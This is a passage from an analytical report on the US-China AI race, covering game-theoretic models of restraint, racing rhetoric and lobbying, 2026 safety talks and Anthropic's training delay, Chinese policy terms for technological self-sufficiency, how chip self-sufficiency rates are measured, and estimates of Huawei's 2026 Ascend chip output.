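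These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model has a single finish line and assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas some safety work makes products more reliable and easier to sell. The result about information concerns knowledge of how close the rivals are, so it isn't an argument against sharing safety methods. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which made both countries safer without weakening either.

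### Two games with different endings

Whether two rivals can agree to hold back depends on what each would gain by cheating. Game theorists illustrate this with two simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by racing while the other holds back. In the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, each does best if both hold back.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff in the stag hunt |
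|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Hold back | Race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the rival does, so a promise to hold back fails unless the players meet repeatedly and can punish cheating. In the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to hold back has no reason to race. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual racing, since neither player wants to be the only one holding back. With these payoffs, a player should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

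A belief that AI is dangerous can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that any race carries a risk of disaster, and that a disaster is worth 0 to both sides. Racing alone was worth 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. At a 25% risk it is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint, and at any higher risk it is worth less. Katzke and Futerman similarly argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

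The main question is how likely officials think they are to lose control of AI. If they put the risk at 2%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and talks will achieve little without inspections and penalties, whereas at 40% they mostly need reassurance about each other. But Rendall and colleagues, drawing on the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, note that some officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. These officials see second place as almost as bad as disaster, so even a large risk would not persuade them to hold back unless they were very sure the other side would too.

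### How a coincidence becomes a challenge

Announcements matter to this process because they are much of what each side sees of the other. In the earlier example with 12 American announcements a year, about 17 of the 35 close pairs occurred by chance, so an official who treated every close pair as a challenge would be wrong nearly half the time.

Suppose the official answers one of those 17 with a new trade restriction. The Chinese government knows that nobody issued a challenge, so it sees the restriction as unprovoked and retaliates. Its retaliation is a genuine reaction, although the exchange began with a coincidence.

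Whether the effect of a scare shrinks or grows depends on how strongly the two sides react. If a scare adds one unit to both sides' levels, five years later that increase has shrunk to a third of a unit in Richardson's stable case and grown to 1.6 units in the unstable case.

Clear examples in AI are hard to find. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, probably by chance. It alarmed Americans because it was good and cheap, and would have done so on any date. The United States tightened its chip controls seven weeks after Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro during Raimondo's visit, but officials had been working on the changes for months. Beijing responded to the American rule on rented chips only with words, although the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Frequent meetings between the two leaders probably help, because they give each side a way to ask what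 the other meant.

### Who gains from the race story

As the air force's missile estimates show, some people benefit when a rival is thought to be ahead. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. *When the chips are down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026) describes technology companies and their leaders as "power brokers" in the US-China race. Governments depend on AI companies for much of what they know about AI, so the companies influence both how officials see the rival and how they respond. Rendall and colleagues draw on the paper for two of the costs of racing: it encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and it makes the two countries less able to work together on safety research.

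Companies can use the story of a race to argue against regulation. OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without the ban, which never became law.

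Abiri grants that AI raises real security problems but rejects the three assumptions needed for deregulation to solve them: that a lead would last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed would make the country safer.

Later evidence has weakened Abiri's argument about lasting leads more than the other arguments. Abiri relied on figures showing that the gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The gap has since widened, even after accounting for harder tests, and a lead that can widen again is more valuable than Abiri suggested.

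The argument that rules don't slow companies much is stronger, though much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. One review cited by Abiri found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI may be different, because a delay of a few weeks matters more to a model developer than to a cement plant. Still, China vets models before companies deploy them, and nobody in Washington seems to think this has taken China out of the competition.

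Abiri's title describes the danger of both countries reasoning this way. Each removes rules because the other might, and both end up with no lasting advantage and less protection against accidents and misuse.

Technology companies in both countries have an interest. Fear of American controls helped Huawei and SMIC argue for Chinese state money. Anthropic wants a crackdown on distillation alongside a slowdown, and that crackdown would protect its own products.

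### Would racing deter China, or keep the safer side ahead?

Jervis himself warned that the spiral isn't the only way states end up in conflict. In the 1930s Britain and France encouraged Hitler by holding back. If a rival is bent on expansion, restraint invites aggression, and arming can deter it. But arming is the wrong policy towards a frightened state, which may be building the same weapons as an aggressive one.

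Deterrence also doesn't usually require being first. A country with far fewer nuclear weapons than its rival can deter an attack if enough would survive for it to strike back. An AI lead would matter much more if it let the leader disarm everyone else, but in that case racing would be a poor way to keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over an AI programme that looked harmless, but they think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI was visibly improving itself.

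A better argument for racing is about safety. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of that lead to make AI safe. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this, since the leader's safety rises with its lead. But the lead may not grow if racing provokes the rival to speed up too. And if racing makes the two sides more hostile, the leader needs a longer lead to be equally safe.

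Rendall and colleagues raise other objections. The leader has to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to use its strength to set up an international safety regime, but it isn't clear how Washington would make Beijing accept one. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and an American monopoly on it could give the same power to a dictator in the United States.

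In late 2026, American companies had some lead over Chinese ones but very little over each other. If one of them slows down, another American company is likely to overtake it long before a Chinese one catches up, so a national lead gives each company much less room to slow down than Aschenbrenner's argument suggests.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

The United States and China agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say such talks give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That insight should help calm the race if Americans have been overestimating China, as they overestimated the Soviet Union. But if they learned that China was close behind, they could speed up.

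The September summit added the formal dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Both aims suit a security dilemma because they reduce fear and accidents without asking either side to give up its position.

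The two leaders were less aligned when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua reported no result from the dialogue. At the regional summit the same day, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). But IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he conceded the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Ng reports that the two leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

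None of this commits either country to build anything more slowly. The only actual delay came from a company, Anthropic. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making sure a model does what its developers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues.

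The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimated effect is small, but one company was pausing only one part of its work while its competitors carried on.

A small step can still matter if the rival copies it. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and by August the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Unlike Kennedy, who could speak for his whole country, Amodei can't bind OpenAI, Google or the White House. Other governments could detect a nuclear explosion, but Beijing has no easy way to check what Anthropic is training. A Chinese laboratory that matched the delay would lose six weeks when it was already months behind.

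## What technological self-sufficiency means

American chip controls and Chinese rare-earth licences have given each government good reason to fear that the other will cut off its supply. The usual remedy is technological self-sufficiency, the ability to keep making and using a technology at a stated level when foreign supply stops. China's leaders have wanted something like this since long before AI chips existed. They have used several terms for it, and writers in English tend to translate them all as "self-sufficiency", which makes the aim sound simpler and more extreme than it is.

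### Four Chinese terms

*Zili gengsheng* (自力更生), usually translated as "self-reliance", literally means "regeneration through one's own efforts", according to MacroPolo (2019), a think tank that studied China's economy. Mao Zedong used the phrase in a speech in July 1960, when the Soviet Union was withdrawing its experts from China (Wilson Center Digital Archive). He called on China to develop the most advanced technology itself. He thought it was a very good thing that Khrushchev had refused to share Soviet technology, because China would have struggled to repay the debt.

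Even under Mao, self-reliance didn't mean giving up trade. *What will self-reliance mean for China?* (Batson, 2022) quotes the historian Jason Kelly, who writes that the Communist Party saw trade with capitalists as "indispensable, but also dangerous" and wanted to control it. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China specialist quoted by MacroPolo, described the goal as keeping "the initiative in one's own hands". ORCA, an Indian research organisation, considers it a critical mistake to treat the phrase as a mere preference for autarky, or doing without foreign trade. But the mistake is easy to make because the slogan is vague. Batson points out that it stirs people's emotions without committing anyone to particular policies, so an official could use it to defend either an import ban or a joint venture with a foreign company.

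*Zizhu chuangxin* (自主创新) usually appears in English as "indigenous innovation". *Chuangxin* means innovation and *zizhu* means acting on one's own decisions, so "self-directed innovation" is a closer translation. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, traces the term to the mid-1990s, and Chinese leaders made it central to their policy in 2006. In a science plan that year, quoted by the Center for Strategic Translation, the State Council warned that "real core technologies cannot be bought" in areas vital to the economy and national security.

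It is less clear whether China has to invent these technologies itself. Writing in China Leadership Monitor, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes a narrow reading, which is about depending less on foreign suppliers, and a broad one, which includes adapting imported technology. Liu Xielin, a Chinese scholar of technology policy, said in 2010 that "indigenous" did not mean "developed by China alone". At a conference in 2006, someone asked a senior official from China's science ministry what the term meant. He replied that all the translations were inaccurate and that the best one was simply "innovation". (This can't have helped much.)

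*Zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", is a common phrase in discussions of network security. Brookings' *China as a “Cyber Great Power”* (2021) reports that President Xi argued China should adopt foreign technology only if it was "controllable", while leaders at the industry ministry stressed that foreign networks usually weren't, so China had to build its own. In practice, a buyer controls a technology if it can inspect it, alter it and keep it running without the supplier's permission. China raised a concern about control when it alleged that Nvidia's H20 chip had a remote shutdown feature.

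The fourth term, *keji zili ziqiang* (科技自立自强), means "science and technology self-reliance and self-strengthening" and has been prominent since 2020. Its *zili*, "standing on one's own", sounds exactly like Mao's *zili*, "one's own strength", but has a different second character. "Self-strengthening" adds an ambition beyond surviving a cut-off, since a country can be self-sufficient and still lag well behind everyone else.

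### What the current five-year plan asks for

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has a part titled self-reliance and self-strengthening. Officials are to use "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. These breakthroughs should be "full-chain", covering every step from materials to finished product.

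For chips, the plan calls for better production of both older and more advanced types, along with Chinese equipment, materials, high-performance processors and high-density memory. For AI, it calls for high-performance chips, the basic software to run on them, and an "independent, controllable, and coordinated" system of hardware and software. Officials are also supposed to build up material reserves and backup industrial capacity, and to strengthen China's advantages in rare earths. Another goal is "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields".

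The plan's main table has 20 national indicators, including binding ones for grain and energy production, but none for chips. Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports a self-sufficiency goal elsewhere in the plan, 85% for seeds. The best-known recent number for chips comes from industry. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026), which cites the newspaper Nikkei, 13 executives proposed 80% by 2030. In September 2026 the government published a separate plan for electronics manufacturing. Chips come first among its measures for basic industrial strength, according to Chi's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The targets Chi lists cover revenue and research spending but not self-sufficiency.

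Officials may have been reluctant to publish another chip target after what happened to the last one.

### Made in China 2025

Made in China 2025 was an industrial strategy that the State Council launched in 2015. People usually say it aimed for China to supply 40% of its own chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, as Tiffert (2023) does in a timeline of Chinese chip policies. But according to the South China Morning Post, Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, gave similar goals of 40% and 75% for key components in general.

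An official advisory committee set out separate figures for chips. In CSET's translation, *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), Chinese output was to meet 41% of the country's demand in 2015, 49% in 2020 and 75% in 2030. There is no figure for 2025, but a straight line between the 2020 and 2030 figures gives 62%.

The result was much lower. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) expected chip production in China to reach $33.6 billion that year, in a market of $183.0 billion, which works out at 18%. IC Insights, which then published the McClean Report, had predicted a similar share, 19.4%, in *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its “Made in China 2025” Goals for ICs* (2021).

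China did miss its target, but comparing 18% with 62% or 70% exaggerates the shortfall. The roadmap's starting point for 2015 was 41%, whereas IC Insights put the rate at only 15.1% in 2014. China can't have gained 26 points in a year, so the two figures must measure different things. Comparing the growth under each method is fairer. The roadmap called for the rate to rise by about half between 2015 and 2025, but by the market researchers' method, it rose by about a fifth.

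### Why published rates differ

The usual self-sufficiency rate is a simple ratio:

self-sufficiency rate = domestic production ÷ domestic consumption

Nearly everything depends on what counts as production. Nikkei Asia's *‘Made in China’ chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency* gives three rates for 2020 alone, and other sources add to the confusion:

| Year | Rate | What the figure covers |
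|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6% | Chips from Chinese-owned factories in China |
| 2020 | 16% | Chips from all factories in China, including foreign-owned ones |
| 2020 | About 30% | Domestic supply, according to Chinese authorities |
| 2022 | 41.4% | Domestic chips by value, according to a deputy head of the Chinese industry association |
| 2024 | 33% | Supply from Chinese companies |
| 2025 | 18% | Chips from all factories in China, including foreign-owned ones |

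Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable* attributes the 41.4% figure to Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, who gave it while explaining that 70% was out of reach. *Made in China 2025*, from the Chinese business school CKGSB, quotes a bank strategist who puts the "substitution rate" at about 80%, mostly for older types of chip.

Some of the gap comes from how researchers value a chip that several companies worked on. Suppose a Chinese design firm pays a Chinese foundry $40 to fabricate a chip and a Chinese packaging firm $10 for packaging, then sells it for $100. If researchers count only the foundry's sales as production, they compare $40 with $100 of consumption and get a self-sufficiency rate of 40%, even though Chinese companies did all the work. IC Insights' *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026* (2022) acknowledges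 the problem and suggests adding a markup.

Adding up every company's sales creates the opposite error, because the same chip then counts as $150. China's industry statistics combine the sales of design, fabrication and packaging firms in this way. Nikkei Asia reports total sales of about $137 billion for 2020, when IC Insights valued the whole Chinese market at $143.4 billion. Dividing the first figure by the second would give a self-sufficiency rate of 96%. A sales total also includes chips that a Chinese company designed and a Taiwanese foundry made, which China could lose if foreign supply were cut off.

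Two other choices matter just as much: whether to measure the number of chips or their value, and whether to classify factories by location or owner. For example, a country might use a million simple chips a year, at $1 each, and 100 AI chips, at $30,000 each. Factories there make 900,000 of the simple chips and ten of the AI chips, but a foreign company owns the plant that makes half of the simple ones.

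| | All factories in the country | Domestically owned factories only |
|---|---|---|
| By number of chips | 90% | 45% |
| By value | 30% | 19% |

All four rates are correct, and a minister could cite whichever one best supported their argument. But a listener couldn't tell from any of them that the country makes only 10% of its AI chips.

The $1 price is realistic. China's exported chips averaged about $0.99 each in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (2026). Most were memory and other simple types, and some were only packaged in China. Higher prices can also raise the value of exports without any new factories. In January and February 2026, the value of China's chip exports rose 72.6% while the number of chips exported rose 13.7%.

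Ownership makes a large difference in the real figures too. IC Insights calculated that factories in China made 16.7% of the chips the country used in 2021, by value. Chinese-owned companies made 6.6%, and foreign companies such as TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung made the other 10.1% at their factories in China.

The ratio also has faults that changing the units would not fix. A country could import all $50 billion of the AI processors it uses and export all $50 billion of the simple memory it makes. Its self-sufficiency rate would be 100%, even though it would have no AI processors if foreign supply stopped.

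The rate can also rise simply because imports fall. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shipments of AI chips to China fell 44% to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, while Huawei shipped 572,000, giving it 28% of the market. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as a year earlier, with other companies' shipments as reported, Huawei's share would have been about 22%. So about six points of Huawei's share came from Nvidia's decline.

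### What self-sufficiency is not

A self-sufficient country can trade freely, unlike an autarkic one, but could manage if the trade stopped. China is far from autarky in chips. It exported $201.9 billion worth in 2025, according to The Star's *As China’s US exports plunge in 2025, Beijing banks on diversification* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025) found that upgrading Chinese industry had sometimes increased demand for highly specialised imports. Chinese officials don't seem to see a conflict between self-sufficiency and working with other countries. In April 2026 vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said Chinese AI had to be able to withstand outside pressure, and in the same speech he called for international cooperation on computing power, data and talent, according to Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation*.

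Technological sovereignty is a government's power to decide for itself which technology the country uses and on what terms. A country could import every chip it uses and still have this power, as long as no supplier could dictate what it did with them. The closest Chinese phrase is "independent and controllable."

A country can also make itself safer by buying from several suppliers in different countries. This helps it withstand an earthquake, a supplier's bankruptcy or a quarrel with one government. It works badly if the suppliers' governments act together, which is why the White House, in its 2025 plan, wanted allies to copy American controls.

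A country can also make itself indispensable to others. According to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmakers need. The US and China suspended their restrictions in October 2025, which suggests that this kind of leverage can deter a cut-off or end one. But if deterrence fails, control of rare earths doesn't give Chinese factories the ability to print circuits.

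### Four things a claim has to state

The claim "China is self-sufficient in chips" is true or false only once the speaker specifies which layer of the supply chain, what level of performance, what quantity, and how long after a cut-off of foreign supplies they mean.

It matters which layer of the supply chain is meant, because a country may be strong in one and weak in the next. Zhang describes a Chinese computing cluster with more than 100,000 AI chips as "fully domestic", on the grounds that its chips are Chinese-designed and its storage and networking components are Chinese. That claim covers design and assembly but leaves open who made the chipmaking equipment.

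Whether China appears self-sufficient in chips depends on the performance of the chips considered, so one expert can report success and another failure in the same year. Hutcheson estimates in *China’s IC Market Flooding* that China has the capacity to meet almost 100% of demand for mature chips, the older types found in cars and washing machines. Hsiao (2026) agrees in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries do well with mature chips, but finds that they still lag in the most advanced chips and that China lags in lithography and high-end measuring equipment.

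The executives' proposals show why a self-sufficiency goal should specify a quantity. Besides the 80% goal, they want China to build and test production lines for 7-nanometre chips using only Chinese equipment, according to TrendForce. This second goal clearly states the layer and the level but not the quantity, so a test line that makes a few hundred wafers a month could meet it without supplying many data centres.

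When people discuss self-sufficiency, the detail they most often leave out is how long production could continue without foreign supplies. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026), for example, forecasts 66% self-sufficiency in advanced chips by 2035. The forecast gives the year China is expected to reach that rate, but not how long its factories could run if foreign supplies suddenly stopped.

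A complete claim might be that a country could fabricate 500,000 processors a year as good as Nvidia's H100 for two years after losing all foreign supplies. Someone could check whether that was true.

### Nine inputs out of ten

A high average can hide one missing part. Suppose that a country makes 100,000 AI chips a year from ten inputs. Its own industry can supply plenty of nine of them, but it makes very little HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and imports the rest. The costs and quantities here are invented:

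| Input | Cost per AI chip | Number of AI chips that domestic supply is enough for, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | $20 | 300,000 |
| Chemicals and gases | $40 | 250,000 |
| Processor fabrication | $1,500 | 120,000 |
| Base with fine wiring | $300 | 130,000 |
| Package assembly | $500 | 110,000 |
| Testing | $200 | 150,000 |
| Circuit boards | $200 | 500,000 |
| Power components | $150 | 400,000 |
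| Cooling | $90 | 600,000 |
| HBM | $1,000 | 8,000 |

Nine of the ten inputs are fully domestic. By value, domestic suppliers provide 77% of everything that goes into the chips. But if imports stop, the country can make only 8,000 AI chips a year, or 8% of what it made before. If Sᵢ is the domestic supply of an input and rᵢ is the amount that each chip needs, then

maximum output = the smallest value of Sᵢ ÷ rᵢ

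After a cut-off, doubling HBM production would double output to 16,000, while doubling assembly capacity would add nothing. A government that spends money wherever progress is easiest will therefore raise its self-sufficiency rate without becoming any safer from a cut-off.

Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a research institute in Beijing, gave Chi the same reason for China's full-chain approach: a break in any link stops the whole system. That is slightly too strong, because engineers can sometimes work around a shortage. If they redesigned the chip to use half as much HBM, the country could make 16,000 chips, though each would run large models more slowly. Zhang himself said that many parts of the Chinese chip industry have domestic alternatives that don't perform as well. In such cases a cut-off lowers quality instead of stopping production, which is another reason to specify both level and quantity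 when claiming self-sufficiency.

### Hard cases

A foreign-owned factory on home soil raises the local production figures, and in a crisis the government could seize the building. Keeping it running is harder. The plant may depend on its head office for software, spare parts and the experienced engineers who know why a process has gone wrong. It should count only for as long as it could run without its owner. (The same question applies to the factories that TSMC has built in the United States.)

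A Chinese chip made with imported machines is a more common case. Chinese-made tools accounted for about 35% of the equipment installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). Most of the new equipment was therefore still foreign. If foreign suppliers stop selling machines, those already installed keep working until they need parts that nobody in China can make. If they stop selling chemicals, a factory may run out within weeks or months.

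The time limit in a claim of self-sufficiency determines which inputs count. Without a limit, perhaps nobody could pass this test, since even a Chinese machine may contain a German lens, and the lens factory may use a Japanese grinder. For a claim about the next two years, an input counts only if lacking it would reduce output in that time. The grinder can probably be ignored, but a claim about the next 20 years would have to include it.

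A stockpile can make a country self-sufficient for a limited time. If the country in the example had stored enough imported HBM for 46,000 AI chips, it could keep producing at full speed for six months after a cut-off. It would make 54,000 chips in the first year and 8,000 in the second. Six months could be long enough if domestic HBM factories were about to open or the dispute was likely to end soon.

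A downloaded foreign model is the most unusual case, because it doesn't wear out and its developer can't recall it. A country whose companies have the weights is self-sufficient in using that model for as long as it has computers to run it on, but not necessarily in making one. If the foreign developer stops publishing weights, users keep what they have, but after a year or two it may be far behind the best models. Training it further on their own data helps, but building a better successor from scratch takes researchers, data and a great many chips.

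## How close China is to making its own AI chips

Huawei has access to most of the other inputs it needs to make AI chips, but it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It designs its own AI chips, called Ascend, and the Chinese foundry SMIC can fabricate the processors, although mostly on foreign machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but that only 240,000 of them will have Chinese HBM.

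### Lithography without EUV

Export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China, so Chinese factories draw their finest patterns with an older type of machine, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV). An immersion machine shines light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water, which sharpens the image. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

An immersion machine can print chips of the 28-nanometre generation in a single exposure, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). To make 7-nanometre-generation chips with such a machine, a factory has to use multipatterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another, each in the gaps left by the last. Every extra pass takes machine time, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the chip. The method works, but the chips cost more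 and the factory makes fewer of them.

Until recently China couldn't make immersion machines either. In July 2026 a Shanghai company, Aishengna, began mass-producing them for delivery the same year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The first customers are the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and China's largest memory maker, CXMT. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China wouldn't make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

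It's too early to call that forecast wrong, because a lot depends on what "commercial scale" means. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China's target is five machines a year, while ASML builds 130. But going from five machines to fifty is a more ordinary problem than building the first one, and even a handful would give SMIC a fallback if ASML stopped selling.

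EUV is much further off. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports the company's claim that 90% of it is Chinese, but puts mass production three to five years away. ASML's production machines have sources of at least 250 watts. Each exposure needs a fixed dose of light, so it would take about 17 times as long at 15 watts as at 250. The 10% that isn't Chinese could include the hardest parts to make.

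Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs a vacuum and extremely smooth mirrors, which replace glass lenses because glass absorbs EUV light. China also has a prototype machine, but James reports that it had produced no chips by August. Epoch AI doesn't expect China's efforts to produce advanced lithography machines to succeed until after 2030.

### What SMIC can fabricate

Transistor density is a better way to compare chip processes than names such as "7-nanometre", which refer to a generation of technology and no longer match any measurement on the chip. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be about 20% denser, while TSMC also moves to denser processes, so TSMC should keep its twofold advantage until at least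 2030.

The other unknown is yield, the share of chips that work. Nobody outside SMIC has reliable figures, and Epoch AI's are assumptions. But the effect of chip size on yield is easy to calculate. If a process leaves D defects per square millimetre, scattered at random, then a die (a single piece of silicon) with an area of A has no defects with probability

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. The same density of defects gives these yields for larger dies:

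| Die | Area in mm² | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, each of two dies | 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two dies | 665 | 18% |
| Close to the largest die a lithography machine can print | 800 | 12% |

This probably explains why Huawei made the processor dies of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, smaller than those of the earlier 910C. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. Huawei got around American controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, Sophgo. Now that Huawei relies on SMIC, it can't accept losing four out of five large dies.

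### The shortage of HBM

HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because manufacturers have to grind each die to a fraction of its normal thickness, and one bad die can ruin a stack of eight or more. CXMT mass-produces ordinary memory but has only recently started on HBM, and Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the best.

Huawei has so far made its AI chips with foreign memory. In the last months of 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

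The chip analysts SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expect CXMT to go from starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so much of this growth will only reach finished chips in 2027. These assumptions about timing cut the 2026 estimate of Ascend chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If CXMT expanded early in the year instead of late, the estimate of 240,000 could be much too low.

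Huawei has also worked around the shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT has HBM and can move 4 terabytes of data a second. The 950PR probably uses memory closer to the kind in phones, which is easier for CXMT to make, and moves only 1.6 terabytes a second. The slower memory is less of a problem when a language model reads a prompt, because this stage involves a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data, which the 950PR does fairly well. Writing an answer requires the 950DT's faster memory because the model has to fetch its weights again and again.

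### Packaging

Packaging is one of China's strengths. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign chip firms for decades, and Huawei's plans depend heavily on packaging. By late 2028 Huawei wants its Ascend 970 to be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's better process will add about 20% in density, so most of the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. But putting more in each package also increases what Huawei loses when one fails.

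In the longer term, Huawei is betting on LogicFolding, its name for stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another. By Huawei's own figures, this makes a phone chip it planned for 2026 54% denser. An AI chip is much harder to stack because it is larger and gives off far more heat. At the yields in the table, both layers would work in about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies, but in about 1% of stacks of the largest dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack much denser circuits.

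Huawei has access to most of the equipment it needs for this. Epoch AI found that American controls don't cover the machines that bond the layers together, though they do cover some of the tools for drilling and filling the connections.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI built up its estimate of 1.5 million chips from the memory available for each type:

| Chip | Memory | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
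|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI published the total in this unit, and the split follows from the speed of each chip. An Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as an H100, which leaves about 0.79 H100-equivalents for each 910C. (The older chip is faster on this measure because it has more silicon, much of it from TSMC.)

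Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips, with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty range, that share is at most 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4% for 2026, generously assuming that Huawei makes two million chips.

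The figure for smuggled HBM is the weakest part of the estimate, since Epoch AI inferred it from sudden jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls it highly speculative. The estimate covers only Huawei, which Epoch AI assumes accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power made by Chinese companies. That share would put the Chinese total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

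### How self-sufficient is that?

The same 1.5 million chips can support almost any answer:

| Measure of self-sufficiency | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese design | 100% | 100% |
| Memory of any kind that Chinese factories could supply | 66% | 57% |
| Chinese HBM, counting only chips that have HBM | 32% | 24% |
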